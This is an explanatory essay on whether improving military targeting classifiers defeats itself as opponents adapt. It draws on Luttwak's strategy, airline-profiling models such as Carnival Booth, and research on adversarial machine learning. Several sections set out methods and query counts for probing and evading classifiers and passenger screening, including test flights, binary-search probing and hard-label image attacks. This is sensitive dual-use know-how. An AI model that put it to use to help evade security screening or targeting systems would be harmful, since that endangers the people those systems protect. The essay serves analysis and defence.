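# Does improving a military targeting classifier defeat itself when the enemy can probe it and adapt?

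## Targeting classifiers and the claim that improving them defeats itself

A targeting classifier is a program trained to label objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets. The data may be video from a drone, a radar image from an aircraft or the heat signature of an engine. Armed forces use the classifier to direct attacks or to advise the people who direct them. The operator is the side that fields the classifier, and the opponent is the side whose people or equipment it is meant to find.

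Opponents adapt to targeting software. Russian units, for example, have painted supply trucks with vivid stripes to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones, according to experts who spoke to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. Cases like this give rise to the claim that improving a targeting classifier defeats itself, because each improvement provokes the change that cancels it. Some versions of this claim are much stronger than others, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the software works and how it fails.

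### From sensor data to a label

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that engineers build a modern image classifier by giving an algorithm a very large number of labelled images, and the algorithm learns from them which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. These regularities are called features. If most of the military trucks in the training images are forest green, or carry the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles in Ukraine, green paint and the letter can become evidence for the label "military truck".

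Once in use, the software picks out patches of the scene that stand out from the background, measures the features of each patch and combines the measurements into a score. It labels a patch "target" if its score is above a threshold.

This sequence is older than today's learned classifiers. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology* (Ratches, 2011) presents it as a chain from raw sensor data through noise removal and detection to classification and identification. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a radar system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with the same structure. A detector proposed candidates, a second stage extracted their features and ranked them by score, and only those that passed a threshold went on to a final classifier, which compared them with stored templates.

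A classifier is reliable only on data that resemble its training examples. Engineers call other data "out of distribution". Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, applied the term to the striped trucks. The classifier still produces a score for such an object, but the score may have little to do with what the object is.

### Hit rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a classifier performs. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 vehicles pass along a road, 20 of them military and 80 civilian, and one classifier gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

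| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged (of 20) | Civilian vehicles flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 24 | 95% | 30% |

All three rows use the same classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 nearly doubles the number of military vehicles found, but it also flags twelve times as many civilian vehicles. At 0.3, more than half of the 43 flagged vehicles are civilian, because most of the traffic is civilian.

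Somebody therefore has to decide which errors to accept. In missile defence, the task is to pick out the re-entry vehicle from the objects that accompany it. Silberman describes designers setting the thresholds for this in advance, based on the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm that they want. Those probabilities also depend on how the features are distributed in each class of object. If an opponent repaints its vehicles, that distribution changes, and the old threshold no longer produces the error rates the designers wanted.

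Refining a classifier means raising its measured accuracy with new data, retraining, a new model or a new threshold. A new threshold only moves the operator from one row of the table to another. Better data or a better model can improve both rates at once, for example from the 16 military and 8 civilian vehicles flagged in the middle row to 18 military and 4 civilian. In either case, developers measure accuracy on examples they already have, before the opponent has had a chance to respond.

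### What happens after the label

The consequences of a classifier's error depend on who or what acts on the label. In the Lincoln Laboratory system, the classifier sent reports to human image analysts. A classifier can also guide a weapon to a target that a human chose. The US-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine flies, reportedly does some of both, since a person picks an object that the software may have flagged and the drone then dives on it.

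In the remaining use, no human picks the target. The US Department of Defense's directive defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts these with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only what a person has selected, and with supervised ones, which a person can monitor and halt. The categories depend on the human's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

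What a disguise has to fool depends on how the classifier is used. Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through dazzle paint, so a person who checks every flag will reject many false alarms. That person helps much less with misses, because when the software screens more footage than anyone could watch, nobody looks again at a truck it passed over. When the classifier only guides a weapon to a chosen target, someone has already recognised the object and the software only has to keep tracking it. When a weapon selects its own targets, misses and false alarms both directly affect what it attacks.

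### How an opponent can respond

An opponent learns from encounters, which are occasions when it comes within the classifier's view and can observe what happens next. A probe is an encounter that the opponent arranges to find out how the classifier responds. The opponent can use what it learns to do any of the following.

- Hide the expected features. Paint does this, and so did the tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked bombers and other aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane.
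- Look like something harmless. A military vehicle that resembles a civilian one leaves the operator to choose between missing it and flagging real civilians as well.
- Field false targets. Russian forces have painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.
- Move or act differently. Vandersippe (1998), in *Paradoxes de la stratégie*, a French staff-college paper, gives travel by night and the dispersal of convoys as answers to air attack on supply lines.
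- Attack the sensor, by jamming it, blinding it or shooting down whatever carries it.

All of these have drawbacks. Vandersippe describes how Israeli tank crews faced Egyptian infantry armed with antitank missiles, an episode he places in the Six-Day War, though historians usually date it to 1973. To attack the men firing the missiles, the crews loaded shells unsuited to fighting other tanks and slowed down so their own infantry could keep up, giving up much of what made tanks useful.

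The enemy's responses also differ in how many detection methods they work against. Stripes that confuse an image classifier do nothing against radar and little against a human eye. Driving at night in small groups makes trucks harder to find by several methods, including some the operator had long before it improved its classifier.

### Decay, backfire and net loss

"Self-defeating" can describe three outcomes. Suppose an operator raises a classifier's hit rate from 60% to 80% without changing its false alarm rate.

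Decay means the gain shrinks as the opponent adapts. After some months of repainting, the hit rate might fall to 65%. Even if it fell back to 60%, the operator would find as many targets as before the improvement. For decay to happen, the opponent must notice that something has changed, have a response that works against the refined classifier, and spread that response through its forces before the operator refines the classifier again. Humphreys described such a cycle to RFE/RL, in which engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the other side could then change the pattern.

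A refinement backfires if, after the opponent adapts, the operator does worse than it would have done without refining. For example, the hit rate might fall to 50% when the old classifier would still have scored 60%. This requires the refinement to cause a response, from either side, that would not otherwise have come and that damages something the operator already had, so a successful disguise is not enough. Trucks that used to drive past the old classifier in daylight might start moving at night, when the old cameras would miss them too. Or the operator, trusting the better software, might reassign the analysts who would have noticed the disguise.

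It is hard to show that refining a classifier backfired, because nobody observed what would have happened if the old one had stayed in use. If the opponent would have painted its trucks to fool the old classifier anyway, that classifier's hit rate would also have dropped, perhaps to 40%, and a refined classifier with a 50% hit rate would still be better.

Refining a classifier is a net loss if it helps for a while, but by less than the same money, engineers and time would have achieved elsewhere. If the refined classifier finds 30 extra trucks before its advantage fades, those trucks have to be weighed against what the same resources could have done in another project. The comparison should also include the burden that adapting places on the opponent, which is small for a coat of paint but may be large for a supply line that can run only at night.

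A report that camouflage fooled a detector is therefore evidence only of decay. Showing that the operator should have left the classifier alone would also require a comparison with how the unimproved classifier would have performed, which such a report lacks.

### Luttwak's argument

Edward Luttwak, a strategist who has advised the US Department of Defense, set out the reasoning behind the claim in *Strategy*, first published in 1987 and enlarged in 2001. He argues that a "linear" common sense holds in most of life, where better means give better results, but that in war a live enemy is "reacting to undo everything being attempted". His example is a force that can advance by a broad paved road or a narrow, unpaved one. The enemy will expect an advance on the better road and defend it, which may make it the worse choice.

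Luttwak extends the argument to equipment. In the passage closest to the present claim, quoted in a Hungarian Conservative magazine article on his work, he writes that when a significant innovation appears "efforts will be made to circumvent it", and that the engineer's search for the optimal design often fails in war for this reason. Hood (2020), an Australian air force engineer, summarises the book's treatment of technology similarly in the review *The Logic of War and Peace*, writing that an advance gives a brief advantage before a countermeasure follows, and then a counter to the countermeasure.

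The effect described so far is decay, but Luttwak goes further and holds that a course of action pursued long enough tends to turn into its opposite. In a 2002 talk on *Strategy* at the Carnegie Council in New York, he called the turning point the "culminating point of success", beyond which victories provoke more resistance than they overcome. As a deliberately extreme example, he said that an antitank weapon no countermeasure could defeat would lead to "no more tanks".

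The weapon in that example still helps its owner, who now faces an enemy without tanks, even though it has no targets left and scores no hits. A classifier could have a similar effect. If the opponent stops sending trucks by road, strikes on trucks fall to zero, but the troops at the front run short of supplies. Vandersippe makes the related point that dispersal and night driving protect convoys but also slow them down, so the value of the air attacks depends on how urgently the enemy needs the supplies. The hit rate alone therefore can't show whether improving a classifier was worthwhile.

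Luttwak's argument allows that new weapons can be useful, because the enemy takes time to react. In his account, surprise suspends the enemy's ability to react, and an innovation can give an advantage until that ability returns. He therefore recommends designs that are less than optimal but can be fielded quickly and with little warning, or that are harder to counter.

The size of the reaction also depends on how conspicuous the advantage is. The Defense and Freedom blog post *diminishing technological advantages* (2007) paraphrases him as saying that a greater advantage brings a quicker and more thorough response. Hood reports that, by the same reasoning, unremarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer.

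Luttwak's practical advice is to diversify. A passage from page 29 of his book, which a reader copied out in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, calls for "diverse second-best equipment alongside their optimal counterparts". Relying only on the optimal design is dangerous because forces with uniform equipment share the same weaknesses. Luttwak also allows, on page 18, that an outside change in the parties' circumstances can outweigh the tendency towards reversal. In the 2002 talk, he treated the routine precision of weapons in the 1991 Gulf War as a major innovation that moved the difficulty from hitting a target to knowing what to hit, which is the problem targeting classifiers try to solve.

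Luttwak's critics have questioned the assumption that the opponent can always react. Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that Luttwak's paradoxes are ordinary trade-offs of risk. He then criticises a later argument of the same type, that American strength in conventional war pushes enemies into irregular war. He writes that this argument rests on the assumption that substantive change is easier for an adversary than for oneself, even though adversaries also have military traditions and other rivals to consider. Echevarria was writing about changes to a whole way of fighting, and painting a truck is far easier. His objection is therefore strongest against difficult responses, such as reorganising a supply system, and some of the ways an improved classifier could backfire depend on such responses.

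Wirtz (2023), in *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, observes that many tactical innovations work only until opponents find a countermeasure, usually soon. But carrier aviation lasted. After the Battle of Midway in 1942, the US Navy capped its battleship programme, and the aircraft carrier became its chief warship. Hood likens Luttwak's cycle of measure and countermeasure to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, in which one must run to stay in the same place. The comparison fits the claim that an improvement's advantage decays, and also the claim that improving brings a net loss, if keeping up takes enough resources. It does not support the claim that improving backfires, because a runner who stops falls behind.

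Steven Postrel, who took an economist's approach in "The Paradoxes of War", his review of the first edition for *Reason*, thought that Luttwak had stopped short of the useful question. If the attacker and the defender each guess which road the other will choose, they may reach an equilibrium, in which neither would change its strategy even after learning the other's. The reversals would then stop. For a classifier, that might happen when the opponent disguises a certain share of its trucks and the operator sets its threshold to match. Whether the operator ends up better or worse off than when it began depends on each side's costs and error rates, which Luttwak's logic does not supply.

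## Airline passenger screening: probing a secret profile with test flights

Airline security is one field where researchers have quantified both sides' choices. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS, which compared each passenger's records with a secret profile of a likely terrorist. *Carnival Booth*, a paper by two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that CAPS made flying less safe than random searches would (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002). It is the clearest published argument that a recognition system can backfire. CAPS selected people to be searched, not attacked, but it was otherwise similar to a targeting classifier, with the FAA as the operator and a terrorist group as the opponent.

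### A secret profile with visible results

The government kept the workings of CAPS secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced them together from news articles, interviews with airport staff and congressional records. On their account, the software looked for patterns in ticket purchases that set past terrorists apart from other travellers. At check-in it gave each passenger a threat score and flagged those with the highest scores on the flight, somewhere between 3% and 8% of passengers. It also flagged a few people at random. Everyone passed through a metal detector and answered basic questions, but flagged passengers might also have to unpack a bag, answer more questions or submit to a body search.

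Passengers could therefore tell whether the system had flagged them. Charles Simonyi, then chief architect at Microsoft, wrote in *Slate* that security staff unpacked his bags on trip after trip before he realised that they were doing it only to him. A group planning an attack could send its members on ordinary flights, with nothing illegal in their luggage, to see who was flagged. Anyone who repeatedly escaped the closer search would be a good choice for the attack, even though the group still did not know what the profile contained. Chakrabarti and Strauss named the method after a fairground stall, where anyone can step up and find out whether they are a winner.

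In their example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely. If it picks them at random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of a search, whatever the group has learned. If it instead searches the 6% with the highest scores and another 2% at random, a member who the group knows does not fit the profile faces only a 2% chance.

To turn this into a chance of arrest, they assumed that a close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and standard screening 25% of the time. Let C be the chance that the profile flags the attacker on the day. The chance of catching him is then:

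- with the profile: 0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5 × C
- with random choice alone: 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.29

The profile does better whenever C is above 6%. If the group has tested a member so often that C is practically zero, the profile catches 26% of attackers and random choice 29%. (Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a gap of four percentage points, but their own figures give three.)

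Against an attacker who hasn't probed, the same formula gives the profile a 56% chance of catching him if C is 60%, nearly twice the chance with random choice. Probing eliminates that gain and leaves a small loss, entirely because the airport moved staff from random searches to the profile. If the airport had hired extra staff for the profile and kept its random searches at 8%, a successful probe would only have returned the rate to 29%, which is decay rather than backfire in the terms used earlier.

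A more accurate profile would therefore do no worse than a crude one against an attacker who has fully tested it, since the rate ends at 26% either way. Refining the profile would backfire only if the airport trusted it enough to replace the last 2% of random searches with profile-based ones, which would lower the rate to 25%.

### How many test flights it takes

A member who flew once without being flagged could still be flagged on a later flight, because CAPS ranked each passenger against the others on the same plane. Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a computer simulation to see how many test flights a group would need. The real distribution of scores was secret, so they tried several bell curves, all with a standard deviation of 20 points. A moderately effective profile gave terrorists an average score of 50 out of 100 and other passengers an average of 30. A highly tuned profile gave terrorists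 an average of 70 and other passengers 20.

Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and required number of test flights. In each simulation, the group flew recruits one after another among 75 random passengers until one had passed the required number of flights without being flagged, and then sent that person on the attack. When the group required four clean flights, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection would have, and when it required six, the profile contributed nothing to detection. The choice of distribution made little difference, and the researchers concluded that a few successful probes would defeat even a highly accurate profile.

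That conclusion leaves out the recruits who failed, because the simulation measured how often the final attacker got caught, not how many people the group had to try before finding him. A rough calculation from the two bell curves suggests that the moderate profile would flag about 29% of recruits on a given flight and the tuned one about 83%. The group would need to try between one and two recruits, on average, to get one through a single flight unflagged under the moderate profile, and about six under the tuned one. The tuned profile therefore makes it harder to find an attacker, but not to carry out the attack once the group has found him.

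The method also depends on four conditions:

- The profile stays the same between the test flights and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that it did, because the Justice Department reviewed the profile only periodically.
- Members can see whether the system has flagged them.
- Probes cost little. A traveller with nothing illegal in his bag goes home afterwards, however high his score.
- The group has many members, and a flag on one makes a flag on the next no more likely.

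For the last of these, Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed to the variety among known terrorists and to a *Newsweek* report that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 had rehearsed on the same flights they later took.

Probing with test flights fails if any of its conditions isn't met. A group can't safely test whether screeners will find a bomb in a suitcase, because the courier goes to prison if they do. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore recommended better bag searches. If the government insisted on keeping a profile, they recommended hiding its results, for example by sending flagged passengers' luggage through a more thorough scanner out of sight. In the version published in the journal *First Monday*, they wrote that people can get round any security system that shows whom it has flagged, however well the operator guards the profile.

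### Random selection as a benchmark

If passengers are selected for search at random, an opponent learns nothing from test flights, because escaping a search yesterday does not change the odds of being searched today. Schneier made this point in *TSA Considering Implementing Randomized Security*, after the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had asked companies whether they could supply devices that send passengers to checkpoint lines at random. Los Angeles Airport has used software to randomise its checkpoints and patrol routes, according to *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication*. Game theorists call deliberate randomising a mixed strategy.

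Even when nobody probes the screening system, searching people in proportion to how likely they are to be terrorists is no more efficient than searching them at random. Press (2009) showed this in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* for an agency that knows each person's likelihood exactly. Suppose one of N people is a terrorist, person i is the terrorist with probability pᵢ, and each search picks person i with probability qᵢ. If person i is the terrorist, it takes 1/qᵢ searches on average to find him, so the overall average is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ across everyone. When the agency searches in proportion to likelihood, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the sum is N. When it searches at random, qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is again N.

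The reason is that the agency keeps searching the same suspicious but innocent people, according to the part of Press's abstract quoted in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (Schneier, 2010). The best rule is to search people in proportion to the square root of their likelihood of being a terrorist, which Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* calls "square-root-biased sampling". Someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist is then searched three times as often.

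Press's calculation applies to screeners who keep no record of whom they have already cleared. It also leaves out any reaction by the terrorist, so it supports random selection as a fair baseline but doesn't show whether using a profile leads terrorists to adapt and defeat it.

### An attacker who gives up

A test flight can also bring the group bad news. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers*, built a model in which it sometimes prevents an attack. Their model has five main quantities:

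- C is the chance that the profile marks a real attacker as high risk.
- r is the share of low-risk passengers whom screeners pick at random for the closer search.
- p1 is the chance that standard screening finds the weapon.
- p2 is the chance that the closer search finds it, which is at least as high as p1.
- T is the lowest chance of success at which the attacker will go ahead.

If he does go ahead, his chance of boarding with the weapon is

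(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p1) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p2).

The part before the plus sign covers an attacker who gets only standard screening, and the part after it covers one who gets the closer search. In these terms, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that enough test flights reduce C to zero and that T is too low to stop anyone.

Martonosi and Barnett considered a lone attacker with C at 60%, r at zero, p1 at 20%, p2 at 85% and T at 25%. If he attacks without probing, he has a 60% chance of facing the closer search, where he succeeds 15% of the time, and a 40% chance of facing standard screening, where he succeeds 80% of the time. His overall chance of success is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 41%. This is above his threshold of 25%, so he attacks.

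If he takes a test flight first, he learns which kind of screening he will get. If screeners pull him aside, he knows an attack would have only a 15% chance of succeeding, and he gives up. If they let him through, he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. His chance of carrying out a successful attack is now 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. This is nine points lower than without the test flight, because he gives up in some cases where he would have got through the closer search.

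This result depends heavily on the threshold T. An attacker who never gives up succeeds 41% of the time whether or not he probes. A more cautious attacker, with a threshold of 50%, would not attack without probing. But he would attack if a test flight showed him that his chance was really 80%. Probing would therefore raise the overall chance of a successful attack from zero to 32%.

Martonosi's doctoral thesis, *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security* (2005), offers a proof that probing never helps a lone attacker. The proof excludes the cautious attacker by assuming that he drops the plan before the test flight unless his overall chance of success, counting the possibility of a flag, already exceeds T. That behavior would be strange, since the thesis also assumes that test flights cost almost nothing.

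The thesis also covers groups, which can replace a flagged member instead of giving up. With five members whom the profile judges independently, p1 at 20%, p2 at 50%, r at 1% and T at 55%, probing raises the chance of success from 71% to 79% when C is 30%. When C is 80%, the chance is 56% without probing and 53% with it. Because 53% is below the threshold, the group in the model abandons the plan. Against a group that probes, the better profile therefore cuts the chance of a successful attack from 79% to at most 53%.

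However, if the profile can detect connections between a group's members, so that a flag on one means a flag on all, a group of five has no advantage over one person flying five times. Martonosi calculates that probing then never helps the group, assuming it follows the same rule for when to give up.

### What a more accurate profile buys

Refining a profile so that it flags more of a group's members increases the number the group has to test. If we ignore random searches and assume that one clean flight is enough, a profile that flags each member independently with probability C makes the group test 1/(1 − C) members on average to find one who passes. The probability that a group of n members contains at least one who passes is 1 − Cⁿ.

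| C | Average number of members tested until one passes | Chance that someone in a group of 5 passes | Chance that someone in a group of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 92% | over 99% |
| 80% | 5 | 67% | 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 100 | 5% | 18% |

Raising C from 60% to 90% quadruples the average number of probes needed to find someone who isn't flagged. It more than halves the chance that a group of five finds such a member, but barely changes the chance for a group of 20. Refining the profile therefore makes probing harder without preventing it, and how much this helps depends on the size of the group and how hard each probe is to carry out.

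Nobody outside the government could say where CAPS stood in this table. Martonosi and Barnett cite a published estimate of 90% to 96% for C, but on September 11 the profile flagged only six of the 19 hijackers, or 32%. Screeners selected three others because of problems with their travel documents. All nine still boarded because the closer search at that time did not look for box cutters, so even a perfect profile would not have stopped the hijackers.

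The quality of the searches can therefore matter more than the quality of the profile. When r is small, the chance of catching an attacker is roughly p1 + C × (p2 − p1). Martonosi and Barnett's guesses, which they call "mildly educated", are 50% for C, 20% for p1 and 50% for p2, giving a 35% chance. An airport could raise this to 40% by improving the screening that everyone gets by five points, provided the closer search improves equally. Improving the profile alone would require raising C by about 17 points to get the same gain. Once a group has found a member whom the profile ignores, raising C no longer helps, while improvements to p1 remain fully effective.

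Chakrabarti and Strauss gave the same advice from the opposite side of the debate. In their model, raising the success rate of standard screening from 25% to 40% lifts the overall catch rate under random selection from 29% to 43%. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* finds that profiling can be detrimental when the screening device is good enough. These results make it plausible that refining a profile is a net loss, but they don't establish it, because raising p1 by five points may cost far more than raising C by 17.

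A profile can also help somewhat without catching anyone, if the people who get past it are worse at carrying out an attack. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models attackers who choose what type of person to recruit and defenders who choose whom to search. In equilibrium, defenders search the more reliable types more often and attackers tend to send less reliable ones.

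### The same assumptions in war

None of these models was built for combat, and several of their assumptions change when a flag can lead to an air strike. The biggest change is in how much a failed probe loses. If each member has a probability C of being flagged, an average of C/(1 − C) members fail before the first one passes, which is 1.5 when C is 60% and nine when C is 90%. Nine failures would waste nine plane tickets for a terrorist group, but an army sending crewed trucks past a classifier that directs strikes could lose nine trucks and their crews. A refinement that increases the losses from probing therefore does more good in war than at an airport.

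The army can risk less on each probe by sending an unmanned vehicle or a dummy, and the operator may then waste a munition on it. The army can also learn without deliberate probes, because its trucks have to drive to the front anyway and somebody will notice which ones come back.

An army probing a targeting classifier is less sure what each probe reveals than a passenger at a checkpoint. A truck may get through because the classifier missed it, because an analyst rejected the flag or because no weapon was free. If a strike hits the truck, its crew's commanders may not know whether software, a human observer or an intercepted radio call revealed it. Each encounter is therefore weak evidence of what the classifier detects, and the army needs more encounters than the table suggests. This uncertainty already provides some of the concealment that Chakrabarti and Strauss wanted to build into airport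 screening.

The assumption of a static profile fits some classifiers better than others. Frequent retraining may undo what the opponent has learned, but only if the new version responds differently to the same disguise. A classifier on a stored weapon may stay the same for much longer.

An army's trucks are also far from independent. They come from a few factories and share a few paint schemes, so a classifier that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. They resemble the linked group in Martonosi's thesis, which gains no advantage from having more members. But an army can alter its trucks instead of waiting for one that happens to get past the classifier. Once it finds a disguise that works, it can copy it across the whole fleet, whereas a terrorist group cannot copy a person. However, one truck that reaches the front achieves very little, while one attacker on a plane can do enormous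 harm. The army therefore needs its disguise to work many times, and every further trip gives the operator another chance to notice it.

Soldiers have no close equivalent to the discouraged attacker, because they drive where they are ordered whatever they think of the odds. Their commander makes the decision, and he may have a threshold of his own. If losses on a road are too high, he can cancel or reroute the convoy, but a commander with many trucks may accept the losses. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge a similar limit in airline security, where deterring an attack on a plane may only move it somewhere else.

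Random selection is the part of airport screening that transfers least well to military targeting. An airport can search random passengers and only annoy them for a few minutes, but an armed force can't attack random vehicles. It can, however, have some analysts watch randomly chosen footage regardless of the classifier's scores. The opponent can't learn to avoid these analysts by studying which trucks the classifier misses. Their work corresponds to the searches that the airport in *Carnival Booth* replaced with profile-based ones, so reassigning them to footage the classifier flags could backfire in the same way.

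## How much an opponent learns from a few encounters

How much an opponent can learn from a few encounters depends on what it wants to know. Finding a disguise that works can take far fewer probes than reconstructing the classifier, because the opponent only has to learn how the classifier labels one object, not how it would label any object. The difference matters because a truck crew that draws fire may not get a second try, whereas an airline passenger with a clean bag can test security screening on as many flights as he can afford.

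### Reconstructing a classifier

An opponent usually sees only a yes or no from a classifier, since a truck either draws a strike or gets through. Each answer gives the opponent at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

An opponent that learns only one bit per probe, such as whether a vehicle was struck, can still find a single threshold quickly. Suppose a classifier flags every vehicle whose engine is more than a certain number of degrees warmer than its surroundings, and the opponent knows only that the number lies between 0 and 100. It first sends a vehicle whose engine is 50 degrees warmer. If that vehicle is struck, the threshold is below 50 and the opponent tries 25 next; otherwise it tries 75. Each probe halves the remaining range, so ten probes narrow it by a factor of 1,024, to about a tenth of a degree. *Query Strategies for Evading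 Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) shows that this method takes log₂(G/η) probes, rounded up, to narrow a range of width G to width η, and that no other method has a better worst case.

Ten probes is the best case, because an answer provides a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely and the answer is always right. If one answer in five is wrong, each provides at most 0.28 bits, and the same precision takes at least 36 probes on average. A probe also reveals less when one outcome is much more likely than the other. An army that loses one truck in 20 on a road learns at most 0.29 bits per trip.

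The number of probes needed also rises with the number of features. If a classifier gives a weight to each of 100 features, and the opponent wants to know every weight to about a thousandth of its range, it needs about 1,000 bits and therefore at least 1,000 probes. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe how much easier this becomes when a classifier also reveals its confidence. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the confidence is a simple function of the weighted sum of the features, so each answer supplies one equation, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the d + 1 unknown numbers in a model with d features. When the operator of an online service hid the confidence scores, copying a model took up to 100 times as many queries, and an army watching for strikes never sees those scores either.

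### Evading a classifier without reconstructing it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, introduced a problem that they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Despite the name, it does not require the adversary to reconstruct the classifier. The adversary starts with one object that the classifier flags and one that it does not, and has an ideal object that it would use if nobody were looking. Every departure from the ideal has a cost. If xᵢ is the value of feature i, xᵢᵃ its value in the ideal object and aᵢ the cost of changing it by one unit, the total cost is

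a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

The adversary's task is to find the lowest-cost object that the classifier does not flag. For a truck, new paint might have a low cost and a smaller engine a high one. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the number of queries needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. In a looser version of the task, the adversary can settle for any unflagged object that costs at most k times the minimum.

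Finding a small set of changes that evades a classifier can be much easier than reconstructing the classifier. Lowd and Meek studied classifiers that add up the weights of features that are either present or absent, as many spam filters do. They proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if every change counts equally, a simple search finds an unflagged object with at most twice the minimum number of changes from the object the opponent would ideally use. The search starts from a known unflagged object and undoes its differences from the ideal object one at a time. It then tries to replace two differences with one. At both stages, it keeps each step that leaves the object unflagged.

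Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of the search on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or obscure words and see whether the message got through. With a list of 1,000 words, it needed a median of 9,000 to 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. With 23,000 words, the median was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. More than half of the disguised messages were within 17% of the fewest word changes possible. The query counts leave out the 16% to 28% of runs in which the spammer never found a word that mattered. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse and did not try to minimise queries.

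Nelson and colleagues extended the result to a much larger family, which they call convex-inducing classifiers. Such a classifier divides all possible objects into a flagged group and an unflagged group, at least one of which is convex, meaning that every mixture of two of its members also belongs to it. A classifier that flags everything sufficiently similar to a typical truck would qualify. For this family, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding a nearly optimal disguise takes only a polynomial number, at least when the cost is a weighted sum like the one above. With 20 features, finding the disguise might take 20², or 400, queries, while reconstructing the boundary might take 2²⁰, or about a million.

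The theorem assumes an adversary who knows which features the classifier uses and can present any combination of them. It also assumes that the classifier never changes and always gives the same answer to the same object. Lowd and Meek left open what happens under three difficulties that an opposing army faces: noisy answers, frequent retraining, and being able only to watch because "issuing any test queries would be prohibitively expensive".

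### Query counts for image classifiers

Researchers have sharply reduced the number of queries needed to fool image classifiers that reveal only their final label. Many of the newer methods first choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel of a photograph, then use repeated halving to find how large the change must be to flip the label. They reverse the choice for a block of pixels, keep the reversal if a smaller change now flips the label, and move on to smaller blocks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that choosing correctly for only the most influential 20% to 30% of pixels is enough to succeed more than 70% of the time.

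The aim of the attack makes a large difference. To hide a truck, an opponent needs the classifier to give it any wrong label, but to pass it off as an ambulance, the opponent needs one particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues sought any wrong label, while Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, sought a chosen one. Both teams used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. The hardened classifiers in the table had been trained on deliberately misleading images with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The limits on how far an attack could alter a pixel vary between the experiments.

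| Aim | Classifier | Query limit | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label (Liu and colleagues) | ordinary, ImageNet | 50 | 55% |
| Any wrong label (Liu and colleagues) | ordinary, ImageNet | 100 | 66% |
| Any wrong label (Liu and colleagues) | ordinary, ImageNet | 1,000 | 98% |
| Any wrong label (Liu and colleagues) | hardened, ImageNet | 1,000 | 49% |
| Chosen label (Yuan and colleagues) | ordinary, ImageNet | 1,000 | 25% |
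| Chosen label (Yuan and colleagues) | ordinary, ImageNet | 5,000 | 40% |
| Chosen label (Yuan and colleagues) | ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81% |
| Chosen label (Yuan and colleagues) | hardened, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 6% |

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. Under the tighter of two limits on how much each image could be changed, they succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, and a successful attack took about 20 queries on average. When Yuan and colleagues supplied 30 photographs instead of one from the ImageNet category they wanted the classifier to output, success within 5,000 queries rose from 40% to 77%.

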